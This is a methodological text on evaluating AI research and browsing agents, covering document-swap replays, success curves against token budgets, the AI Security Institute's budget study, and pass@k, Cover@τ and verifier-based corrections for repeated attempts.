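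Traces are more reliable for finding wasted effort. In *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), agents traded shares and cryptocurrencies with pretend money in live markets for 30 days. A language model graded 170 decision records for each of four models on four measures, each from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.81 to 0.91 for gathering enough information but 0.58 to 0.73 for using their tools efficiently, which was every model's lowest grade. They gathered enough information partly by making redundant tool calls.

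Choosing a suitable tool and using it correctly were also separate problems. Grok-4.20 was better than Qwen3-Max at finding suitable tools, but only 67% of its calls were valid, compared with 98% for Qwen3-Max. Grok-4.20 had the lowest overall score for using the extra tools, yet it earned the highest return of the agents that had them. Thirty days of profit in a market is weak evidence of skill, so the records are more informative than the result. Coverage and efficiency are graded on separate scales, and a count of repeated calls would make the waste easier to judge.

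### Swapping a document and replaying the run

To find out whether a page caused an answer, an evaluator can change the page and run the agent again. The evaluator keeps the saved run up to the point where the page first appeared, then reruns the agent from there several times under three conditions: with the original page, a neutral page of similar length on the same topic, and a copy of the original with one crucial detail changed.

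Suppose an agent found the name of a quartet, *The Cork Oak*, in a concert programme. The evaluator replays the run 20 times in each condition, using a programme altered to change the name to *The Silver Birch*.

| Page in the replay | Answers *The Cork Oak* | Answers *The Silver Birch* | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programme | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral programme | 8 | 0 | 12 |
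| Altered programme | 4 | 14 | 2 |

In these invented results, the programme raises the number of correct answers from 8 to 18. The agent answered *The Silver Birch* 14 times, which is strong evidence that it was taking the title from the page, since it is unlikely to have got that title anywhere else. The 8 correct answers with the neutral programme must have come from memory, a lucky guess or another page. The evaluator can narrow this down by making the same change to every document that gives the title, which is practical in a fixed collection. The replays with the original page are essential because without them the evaluator would attribute chance changes in the answers to the swap.

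Pagadala and colleagues made a simpler swap, giving some agents a decisive passage at the start of a run and others a neutral one. The decisive passage raised accuracy by 51 points over the neutral one for Qwen3.5 and by 22 for Nemotron, so the content of the passage mattered, not just the extra text in the context. But the researchers chose the passages, so the result doesn't show which pages the agents depended on in ordinary searches.

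Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, tested pages that an agent had found itself. Their agent, a small Qwen model, answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA with up to four searches each. The researchers deleted each paragraph it read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run. They then compared the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of rounds.

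One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a paragraph that named the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. This paragraph was essential to the search because it supplied the name for the next query. An evaluator who traces the search by checking each page only for the answer would miss the paragraph's importance. To catch such pages, an evaluator who swaps a document should check both the next query and the final answer for changes.

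The researchers conclude that 36% of the paragraphs were important in this way, helping the run but not a model that read them on their own. This figure is probably too high. Most HotpotQA questions need facts from only two articles, and the agent read up to ten paragraphs per search, so a third of them are unlikely to have been essential. The measure counts any net benefit, so a paragraph that saved one round counts the same as one that supplied a vital name. Deleting a paragraph can also change a run for no meaningful reason. The share of deletions that improved the run would roughly indicate how often this happened.

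A swap can miss real dependence too. *DataTrace* (2026), a test of agents that trace faults in data systems to their cause, replaced each key piece of evidence with a notice of restricted access when the agent first reached it, then let the agent continue however it liked. Diagnoses changed only modestly more often when they had seemed to rest on the hidden evidence than when they hadn't. The agents may have found the same information elsewhere. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the changes were due to chance, because they hadn't done repeated runs with the original evidence.

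An unchanged answer after one swap shows only that the agent didn't need that page on that run. If two pages name the quartet, swapping either one may have no effect, while swapping both makes the agent fail. The evaluator should therefore swap related pages together as well as separately, starting with those that the trace shows were the source of the answer or of a crucial query. Each swap requires several full replays, so the evaluator can reasonably test a random sample of correct runs this way and use only traces for the rest.

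## Measuring how success changes with the budget

Under a single generous budget, an agent that reaches *The Cork Oak* on its forty-first guess gets the same score as one that remembers the title. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to measure success at many budgets and plot the results. A curve that levels off early suggests recall or efficient searching, while one that keeps climbing suggests that many correct answers depend on long runs.

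### Building the curve

The evaluator first chooses a unit for the budget. Time is convenient, but it also depends on how fast a company's servers respond. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents between 5 and 20 minutes for realistic computer tasks, stopped any run that went over, and graded whatever it had produced. Claude Opus 4.7 took 5.5 minutes per task on average and DeepSeek V4 Pro took 10.1, so the limits probably lowered DeepSeek's score more, even if slow servers caused some of the delay.

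Counting tokens avoids this problem, but the total can be much larger than the length of the trajectory, because the model processes the whole context again at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the trajectory is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 2.5 million. An evaluator should therefore say whether a token limit includes this repeated input.

The next step is to run every question, preferably several times, with the largest limit the evaluator can afford. For each run, the evaluator records whether the answer was correct and how many tokens the agent had used when it submitted it. Success at a budget of t tokens is then:

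S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

N is the number of runs. For run i, sᵢ is 1 if the agent answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used when it submitted the correct answer. The last term is 1 if κᵢ is at most t, and 0 otherwise. S(t) is therefore the share of all runs that produced a correct answer within t tokens.

This table shows the results for the invented agent that answered 58 of 100 questions correctly, with one run per question.

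| Tokens allowed | Correct so far | Wrong so far | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 31 | 7 | 62 |
| 200,000 | 46 | 15 | 39 |
| 500,000 | 52 | 21 | 27 |
| 1 million | 55 | 27 | 18 |
| 2 million | 58 | 33 | 9 |

The curve plots only the "correct" column, but the other two help to explain its shape.

### Reading its shape

Evaluators usually plot the budget on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. A steady rise on this scale means that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points, so each point requires a larger increase in budget than the one before. The invented agent gained 12 points between 200,000 and 2 million tokens. If the trend continued, gaining another 12 would require a budget of 20 million tokens.

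This agent's curve was still rising at the cap, with 3 of the 58 correct answers arriving in the last doubling of the budget. Its 58% score therefore depends partly on where the evaluator set the cap. The "still running" column shows nine unfinished runs, so a higher cap could have raised the score to at most 67%. Another agent that scored 58% with no unfinished runs would gain nothing from a higher cap unless something made it search for longer.

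A plateau can mean that extra tokens don't help, or that hardly any runs were still using them. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when another model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent. When models got no feedback on whether their answers were right, this rule ended 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam, and only 2% used up their tokens. A flat curve near the cap is therefore weak evidence of what those models could have done with the remaining tokens. But the models were prompted to try a different approach after every submission, so their repeated answers do suggest that they had no new approaches left.

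A rising curve isn't proof of skill either, because extra guesses and leaked answers can produce one too.

### What the Institute's study found

McFadyen and colleagues' study, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in June 2026, contains the broadest set of budget curves for current agents. The researchers tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on its submissions and five times without, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. Every run used the same simple harness, which summarised earlier steps when the context became too long. The researchers also reused results from two cybersecurity evaluations of a partly different group of models.

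They compared success at the full token cap with success at a budget typical of published evaluations. The table's last column shows each gain adjusted for the size of the budget increase.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
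| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The study concludes that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. This conclusion is reasonable for SWE-Bench Pro but misleading for TerminalBench, where the gain is small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. TerminalBench gained more for its increase in budget than Humanity's Last Exam did, and all six models were still improving at the TerminalBench cap. The typical budget of 7.3 million tokens is also based on the longest time limit for any TerminalBench task, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so the usual budget for most tasks is probably much smaller.

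The FrontierMath result is less certain. With only 12 tasks, a gain of 11.7 points equals about 1.4 tasks. The gain also varied between models, with a spread of 11 points around the average. The spread on Humanity's Last Exam was similar, at 10.4 points.

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam also doesn't measure the effect of web searching, because the models had no tools on that benchmark. They used the extra tokens for reasoning and new submissions, and a run counted as correct if any submission was right. The average gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Both figures may be a little high, because the 64,000-token limit in published tests covers only the text a model writes, while the study applied it to all tokens the model processed.

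Estimating a typical budget is difficult because many evaluators don't publish theirs. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token limit. Readers of those results can't tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a small budget.

One cybersecurity test had 71 tasks in which an agent had to find a hidden string by breaking into a system or solving a similar puzzle, and all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, capped at 100 million tokens. The oldest and newest of the five models tested both levelled off before the cap, but the oldest got stuck early, while the newest completed most of the steps. You can't see this difference from the slope alone.

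### Reach, efficiency and reliability

McFadyen and colleagues separated three of the reasons a newer model can score higher. **Reach** is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two runs. **Efficiency** is the number of tokens it writes to solve a task within its reach. **Reliability** is the share of its runs on tasks within its reach that succeed.

Suppose an old agent needs 2 million tokens to trace the garden to Anton Verrel and a new one needs 200,000. With a limit of 500,000 tokens, only the new agent succeeds, so it appears to have a new ability. Raising the limit to 5 million lets both succeed, which shows that the difference is in efficiency. If the old agent had still failed with 5 million tokens, a shortage of tokens would be a much less likely explanation. Whether an agent succeeds with a large budget is therefore better evidence of its competence than whether it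 succeeds with a small one.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks (the five main ones and the 71 cybersecurity tasks). From the oldest model to the newest, the fitted trend rose 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the cybersecurity tasks, 25 on TerminalBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity tasks, the increase was concentrated on harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

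Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks. Going by the trend, the newest model wrote about a quarter as many tokens per solved task as the oldest on the cybersecurity tasks, and about half as many on HealthBench. Efficiency did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. These comparisons could be unfair to newer models, which solve harder tasks that may need more tokens, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve. The overall pattern was the same, although FrontierMath had too few such tasks to include.

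All the models had the same budget caps, so higher caps don't explain why the newer ones did better. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the others. A test with a small budget would therefore have understated the progress between generations.

But a gain in reliability can look like a gain in reach. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each run. Its chance of solving the task at least twice in five runs is only 8%. For a newer model with a 50% success rate per run, that chance is 81%. The analysis would probably count the task as newly within reach, although the older model could sometimes solve it. To check, an evaluator could give the older model many more runs on the tasks that only the newer one reached.

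Greater reach can also come from prior knowledge. The study used FrontierMath's public problems, and the researchers warn that newer models may have seen some of them in training. A budget curve can't detect this, so the evaluator still needs the closed-book and recency tests.

### Does token use explain 80% of success?

Anthropic's 2025 post about its multi-agent research system makes a much stronger claim about budgets, reporting that token use alone "explains 80% of the variance" in performance on BrowseComp, and that adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raises this to 95%. These figures don't show that 80% of an agent's success comes from spending tokens, or that most of the rest comes from the model.

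Variance measures how much scores differ from one another. If token use explains 80% of it, someone who knows only how many tokens each system used can predict most of the differences between their scores. The figure depends heavily on which systems are compared. Suppose that differences in token use shift scores by a standard deviation of 8 points, and everything else independently shifts them by 4. Token use then explains 8² / (8² + 4²), or 80% of the variance. If the same evaluator tests a narrower range of budgets, so that token use shifts scores by only 2 points, it explains 20%, even though an extra token has the same effect on scores as before.

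Token use can also predict success without causing it. GPT-5 searched far more than Qwen3-32B on BrowseComp-Plus, but it is a stronger model in other ways, so forcing Qwen3-32B to search as often wouldn't necessarily close the gap. When stronger models also use more tokens, some of the variance could be attributed to either the model or token use, and a calculation that starts with tokens attributes all of that shared variance to tokens. The 15 points left for the other two factors may therefore greatly understate the importance of the model.

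Anthropic's post doesn't include the data or method behind the figure, so readers can't tell whether it compares questions, runs or whole systems. The post also reports that upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Claude Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. This is useful evidence that the model matters, but doubling is a modest increase. If an agent gains 12 points per tenfold increase in budget, doubling the budget adds only 3.6 points, and a new model could easily add more.

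The 80% figure is a reasonable sign that token use matters on BrowseComp, as we would expect, since the questions are hard to answer without long searches. But measuring how much it matters requires an experiment that changes only the budget and keeps the model, harness and questions the same.

### Cases where longer runs didn't help

In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government testing bodies tested two unnamed models on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles from professional competitions. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference to Model E's success rate, even though the model reached its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed.

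A possible reason is that Model E made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs across the exercise. Model F, the other model, usually gave up long before it reached the cap. Hitting a cap is therefore weak evidence that the cap caused a failure, and the evaluator has to raise the cap to find out.

Model E solved only about 10% of the Cybench tasks, so most of them may have been too hard for it. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of a version of the same test in a later study. Seah and colleagues' conclusion that returns diminished before 1 million tokens fairly describes their two models. It shouldn't guide budgets for stronger models, because all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on their set of cybersecurity puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens.

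The evidence from programming is weaker. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) plotted coding agents' scores against the tokens they used. Scores rose at first, then levelled off or fell. But each point on the plot was a different combination of model and harness, so the agents that used the most tokens may simply have been worse at the tasks. Anthropic's 80% figure has the same weakness, although the two analyses suggest opposite conclusions.

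One comparison in *BeyondSWE* keeps the model and harness the same. With a prompt that encouraged it to search as part of its coding, GPT-5.4 made about 2.8 times as many web searches, and its average score rose from 48.5 to 56.7. The prompt may also have changed how the model used the results, so the extra searches may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that longer searching can help.

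*ATLAS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could search in several rounds to recommend places, such as restaurants, that met a user's requirements. The researchers varied the limit for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, between two and eight rounds.

| Maximum rounds | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 73.3% | 75.6% | 79.1% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
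| Average rounds used | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.99 | 2.08 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

Success didn't rise steadily as the limit on rounds increased, but the drop at the end probably means little. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 86 questions, which would make the drop from seven rounds to eight a difference of three questions. The agent also used only 2.42 rounds on average when it was allowed eight. Most runs would have finished under a much lower limit, so the experiment mainly measured the effect of allowing the agent to continue. Evaluators who change a limit should report how much of it the agent used.

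### Why hard tasks make long runs look useless

Short runs nearly always look better than long ones in a simple comparison. In Seah and colleagues' exercise, failed runs took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones. With the standard prompt, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful runs 28. Someone could conclude from this that agents should stop after 30 messages.

A question's difficulty affects both the length of a run and its result. An agent answers an easy question quickly and stops, but it may work on a hard one until it reaches the limit. In *ATLAS-Bench*, agents made an average of 6.1 tool calls per question in Shanghai's Huangpu district and succeeded on 63.7% of the questions that had a suitable answer. In Dabancheng, a district of Urumqi, they made 3.9 calls and succeeded on 80.8%. The extra calls are unlikely to have caused the failures, because the Huangpu questions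 contained more requirements and the agents had to choose from about 35 times as many places.

The invented agent shows the same pattern. Of the 38 runs that finished within 50,000 tokens, 31 (82%) were correct. Of the nine that finished between 1 million and 2 million tokens, three were correct. The long runs were much less accurate, but the agent would have missed those three correct answers with a budget of 1 million tokens.

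Evaluators should therefore compare the same questions at different budgets. They can also calculate what share of the runs still going at a given point succeeded later. For the invented agent, 18 runs were still going at 1 million tokens, and three of them (17%) succeeded in the next million. Whether the extra tokens are worth paying for depends on the value of a correct answer and the harm from the six wrong answers the agent gave in the same period.

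### Cutting old runs short or starting new ones

The formula for the curve uses finished runs. To estimate success at 200,000 tokens, the evaluator takes the runs with a 2-million-token limit and counts any correct answer that came after the first 200,000 tokens as a failure. This requires no new runs and gives a result for every budget up to the original limit. It also compares budgets on the same runs, so random differences between runs can't affect the comparison.

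Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, used this method with money instead of tokens. They ran agents on Cybench, mostly with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and calculated what the scores would have been with a limit of $0.80. Spending beyond $0.80 added 18.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 10.3 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 2.6 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 gained little because it had already solved 91.5% of the tasks for less than $0.80 each.

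DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to gain nothing, but its runs were originally limited to $0.75, so applying a limit of $0.80 couldn't change any result. Kassianik and colleagues rightly warn against treating the zero as a sign that the model can't use a larger budget. Seah and colleagues' curves have a milder version of this problem because they combine runs that stopped at 2.5 million tokens with runs that could continue to 5 million. The first group couldn't produce any successes after 2.5 million tokens, so the combined curve would be too flat from there on. Their separate comparison of the two limits doesn't have this flaw.

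Cutting runs short also assumes that an agent with a small budget would have behaved the same way. This is plausible if the agent doesn't know its limit, as in Kassianik and colleagues' study. An agent that knows it has only 200,000 tokens might skip a final check or pursue the most promising composer first. The harness can also change the result by asking for an answer when the budget runs out, as *LiveBrowseComp*'s did. An agent that strongly suspected Verrel would then submit that name and might be right, but a longer run cut off at the same point would count as a failure.

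Fresh runs at each budget include these effects. They take more compute, and chance can move the curve up or down, so each budget needs enough runs to give a stable average. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, gave agents 15, 30 or 50 messages to make a forecast about research, such as which of four new papers would receive the most citations. The agents worked offline with a fixed set of earlier evidence, so they couldn't use a longer run to find the answer online. Higher limits generally improved their accuracy. However, the highest limit was only about three times the lowest, and the amount of work in a message can vary widely.

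Even fresh runs can fail to test a larger budget. Kassianik and colleagues also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on a set of investigations into recorded cyberattacks. It scored 73.0% with a limit of $2.10 per question and 73.9% with a limit of $4.20. The agent's total spending fell from $43.50 to $39.29 when the limit doubled, although the researchers treat the scores as evidence that extra budget didn't help. Average spending was below $0.50 per attempt in both cases, so few runs can have needed the higher limit. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 8 of the 93 attempts under the lower budget and 14 under the higher one. The 95% interval for the change in score was also wide, from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9.

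The most practical approach is to cut long runs short to draw the whole curve, then do fresh runs at two or three budgets to check it. Suppose the invented agent scores 58% with 2 million tokens. It scores 46% when the evaluator cuts those runs at 200,000 tokens, but 51% in fresh runs where it knows about that limit. The extra 1.8 million tokens then add about 7 points instead of 12, because the agent can partly make up for a small budget by planning for it. If people will use the agent with a limit it knows about, the evaluator should report the 7-point gain.

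## Correcting for repeated attempts

An agent can use a large budget on one long run or on many attempts at the same question. If one correct attempt is enough to count the question as solved, the score rises with the number of attempts, even when the agent is only guessing. To correct for this, an evaluator needs to know how many answers the agent submitted, what it learned after each one, and who chose the final answer.

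### Calculating pass@k

Suppose an agent has a probability p of answering a question correctly, and each attempt is independent of the others. It gets k attempts in a row wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one is right is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. For a whole test, the evaluator calculates this chance for each question and averages the results.

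The evaluator has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this gives answers that are too low on average. The paper uses a different estimator. If the agent made n attempts at a question and got c of them right, then for any k up to n:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

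C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For an agent that got 2 of 10 attempts right, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, which gives a pass@5 of 78%, compared with 67% from the obvious method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an evaluator can use one batch of runs to estimate pass@k for every smaller k, without separate tests for pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10.

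Both formulas assume that attempts are independent. An agent that can see its earlier answers may avoid repeating them or get stuck on one, so when an agent resubmits within a run, the evaluator has to count successes directly.

### Where the successes fall

The average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass@10. If a pass@1 of 10% comes from a 10% chance on every question, pass@10 is 65%. If the agent always answers the same tenth of the questions correctly and always fails the rest, pass@10 is still 10%.

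Real models fall between these extremes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, succeeded on 27% of its attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 96% of them within ten attempts. Its success rates on the individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them. Adding attempts from a second model, Gemma-7B, would help less than one might hope, since it struggled with many of the same problems.

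Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose a measure that makes this spread visible. Cover@τ is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Suppose the invented agent with a 58% success rate attempts each of its 100 questions ten times, with these results:

| Correct runs out of ten | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42 |
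| 6 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 0 | 18 |

The model's pass@1, its average success rate on a single attempt, is 58%. Its pass@10, the share of questions it answers correctly at least once in ten attempts, is 82%. Someone who needs the right answer at least eight times in ten can depend on it for only 42% of the questions, which is its Cover@0.8.

Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over every threshold from 0 to 1, with weights of k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. All thresholds count equally when k is 1, but when k is 100, thresholds below 5% carry more than 99% of the weight, so pass@100 mostly reflects whether the agent ever succeeds. The choice of threshold can change which model looks better. On one group of mathematics tasks, a model trained with GRPO had a higher Cover@0.2 than one trained with GSPO (22.7% against 20.3%), but a lower Cover@0.8 (12.0% against 15.4%).

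### What guessing would score

Someone who guesses blindly among five options has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. If they never repeat a guess, they are certain to be right by the fifth. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), a study of models that generate their own training problems, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

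An evaluator who has only multiple-choice results can estimate how much of the score is luck. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses a simple model in which the test-taker knows the answers to a fraction K of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest. If accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, then a = K + (1 − K)c, which gives:

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

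If a model scores 60% on questions with five options, then K, the share it can answer without guessing, is 50%, and lucky guesses supply the other 10 points. With ten attempts at each question, the chance of at least one lucky guess is 89%, so the model would score 50% + 50% × 89%, or about 95%. That is a gain of 35 points with no change in competence. The split between competence and guessing is approximate, because a model that can rule out two of the options will guess right more than one time in five.

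Open-ended questions are harder to answer by guessing, but sometimes only slightly. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues suspected that the answers to many tests come from a fairly small set of common ones. They built a baseline that ignores the question and lists answers in order of their frequency in the training set. On mathematics and factual questions, this list beat repeated sampling from some language models. It also needed far fewer attempts, according to a summary of the work by Honovich and Levy (2025).

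The same check would work for a browsing test. An evaluator can collect the most common answers to similar questions, such as large countries or recent years, and score the first k of them as if an agent had submitted them. If the list gets 20% and the agent's pass@k is 25%, the agent did only slightly better than guessing common answers.

### Choosing among the attempts

Extra attempts help a user only if someone can pick out the right one. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, a 2025 study from the company OPPO, tested an agent built on GPT-4.1 on the GAIA assistant tasks. The agent scored 55.8% with a single run, and at least one of four runs was correct on 69.1% of tasks (pass@4). The score was 63.0% when a language model compared the four answers and chose one, and 56.8% when the most common answer was used. Voting therefore gained only 1 of the roughly 13 points that a perfect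 choice would have added.

Majority voting works when the right answer is the most common one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each problem in a mathematics set and found many problems where correct answers appeared but were rare. On Iyengar's mathematics problems, repeated sampling eventually produced at least one right answer for 98% of them, while the accuracy of majority voting levelled off near 43%.

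An automatic checker can find a rare correct answer, but it may also accept wrong ones. Suppose an agent is right on 10% of attempts, and the harness keeps retrying until the checker accepts an answer. The checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. On each attempt, it accepts a right answer with probability 0.10 and a wrong one with probability 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. Iyengar gives the general formula. If a is the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of ending with a right answer after at most N attempts is:

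(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| 100 | 69% | 31% | Almost 0% |

The success rate can't exceed 0.10 / 0.145, or 69%, however many attempts the agent makes. More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts an answer, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. A better checker would raise this limit to about 96% if it accepted only 0.5% of wrong answers.

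The limit is lower on harder questions. If the agent is right on only 1% of attempts, the original checker accepts so many wrong answers that only 17% of accepted answers are right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming, where buggy code can pass the tests. A few attempts solve the easy tasks, and the accepted solutions to the remaining hard ones are more likely to be wrong. When the researchers penalized wrong solutions, extra attempts soon stopped helping and eventually made results worse.

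Adding more checkers may not solve the problem, because they may all make the same mistakes. On one of Iyengar's mathematics tests, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote among such judges can make accepted answers less reliable if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger proportion than that of right ones. Iyengar found that this happened on the mathematics test but not on GPQA's science questions.

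Repeated attempts also inflate a benchmark score by giving the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues rechecked their grader for Humanity's Last Exam and found that it had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong submissions, or about 0.05%. At that rate, grader errors could add up to 0.5 percentage points to a score over ten attempts, 4.9 over a hundred, and nearly 40 at the study's limit of 999. The models gained most of their extra successes within 13 submissions, so these errors can't explain the study's results, but an evaluator who lets agents submit hundreds of answers needs an exceptionally accurate grader.

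### The most that blind attempts can contribute

Suppose an agent can submit up to 10,000 answers, learns only whether each one passes, and stops when one does. The run can end in 10,001 ways, because it can stop at any of the 10,000 answers or finish with none passing. The feedback can therefore supply at most log₂(10,001), or about 13 bits of information, where each bit is enough to halve the number of possibilities.

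Ten thousand blind attempts are enough to find a four-digit code, since there are only 10,000 of them. A random string of 40 letters has 26⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 188 bits, so the same number of attempts would have less than a 1 in 10⁵² chance of finding it. If an agent submits the correct string, its attempts can account for only about 13 of those bits. The other 175 or so must have come from somewhere else, such as the model's weights, a calculation, a web page or a leaked answer.

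The limit also applies to an agent whose guesses are better than random. Making 10,000 attempts can multiply its chance of success by at most 10,000. If each attempt at a long program has a 1 in a billion chance of working, all 10,000 together have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance. Making many attempts is therefore a poor explanation for success on tasks with an enormous number of plausible answers.

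For most browsing questions, how easily an agent can guess the answer depends on the number of plausible answers, not the length of the right one. If there are 500 string quartets named after trees, finding *The Cork Oak* takes only about 9 bits of information, and an agent with a list of them and a few hundred submissions could find it without doing any research.

The limit doesn't hold when the agent gets partial feedback. If the checker reports how many of the 40 letters are in the right place, the agent can change one letter at a time and keep each change that raises the count. It needs at most 26 tries per letter, or 1,040 in total. HealthBench, one of the tests in McFadyen and colleagues' study, gives this kind of help when feedback is on, because the harness reports how many points each response earned. Error messages and lists of failed software tests can also provide partial feedback.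 Search results give the agent information between submissions too, so the evaluator needs a log of everything the agent received as well as a count of its answers.

### What extra attempts added in practice

The UK AI Security Institute's study of token budgets tested resubmission and restarts on the same models. The table's two "gain" columns show how many points success rose from the first submission to the best submission in a run. The last two columns compare one long run with ten runs that together use the same number of tokens, and the ten count as a success if any one of them succeeds.

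| Benchmark | Gain with correctness feedback | Gain without feedback | One long run | Any of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 | 8.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Correctness feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The models' first submissions were right about 24% of the time. Resubmitting raised the success rate to about 50% with feedback and 33% without it. On the other four benchmarks, feedback clearly improved the final success rate only on SWE-Bench Pro.

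On Humanity's Last Exam, the models were told only whether each submission passed or failed, and they made 90% of their gains within 13 submissions. Feedback on 13 submissions supplies less than 4 bits of information, so for most of the questions they eventually solved, the models must have been able to produce a short list of plausible answers that included the right one. Being able to produce that list is real knowledge, but much less than knowing the answer, and a user who can't check the list would benefit little from it.

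Even the 9.3-point gain without feedback overstates what a user would get, because any correct submission counted, even though the model had no way to identify the correct one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, which they consider closer to ordinary use, success fell most on HealthBench, because models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct solution kept it. This can only be true when the last submission is scored, because scoring the first would remove the whole 12.7-point gain.

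Splitting the budget over ten runs helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the models had no tools and could reach an answer quickly. It helped little on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, where a short run may end before the agent makes useful progress. Ten runs began to outperform one at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and at least 9 million on FrontierMath.

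HealthBench's 28-point gain from splitting deserves less trust than the others. A response counted as a success if it scored above 0.38 out of 1, and the grader was noisy. In a check against two stronger graders, it scored 17% of responses too high by more than 0.2, and about as many too low by more than 0.2. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out on average. That may be true for a single run, but when a success in any of ten runs counts, one inflated score is enough to record a success.

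Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks, partly because they already solved more tasks in one run and had less room to improve. But on FrontierMath, three of the newer models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, which a lack of room to improve can't explain. They were probably building on earlier work during the long runs. The FrontierMath comparison used only 12 tasks, so its result could easily change in a larger test.

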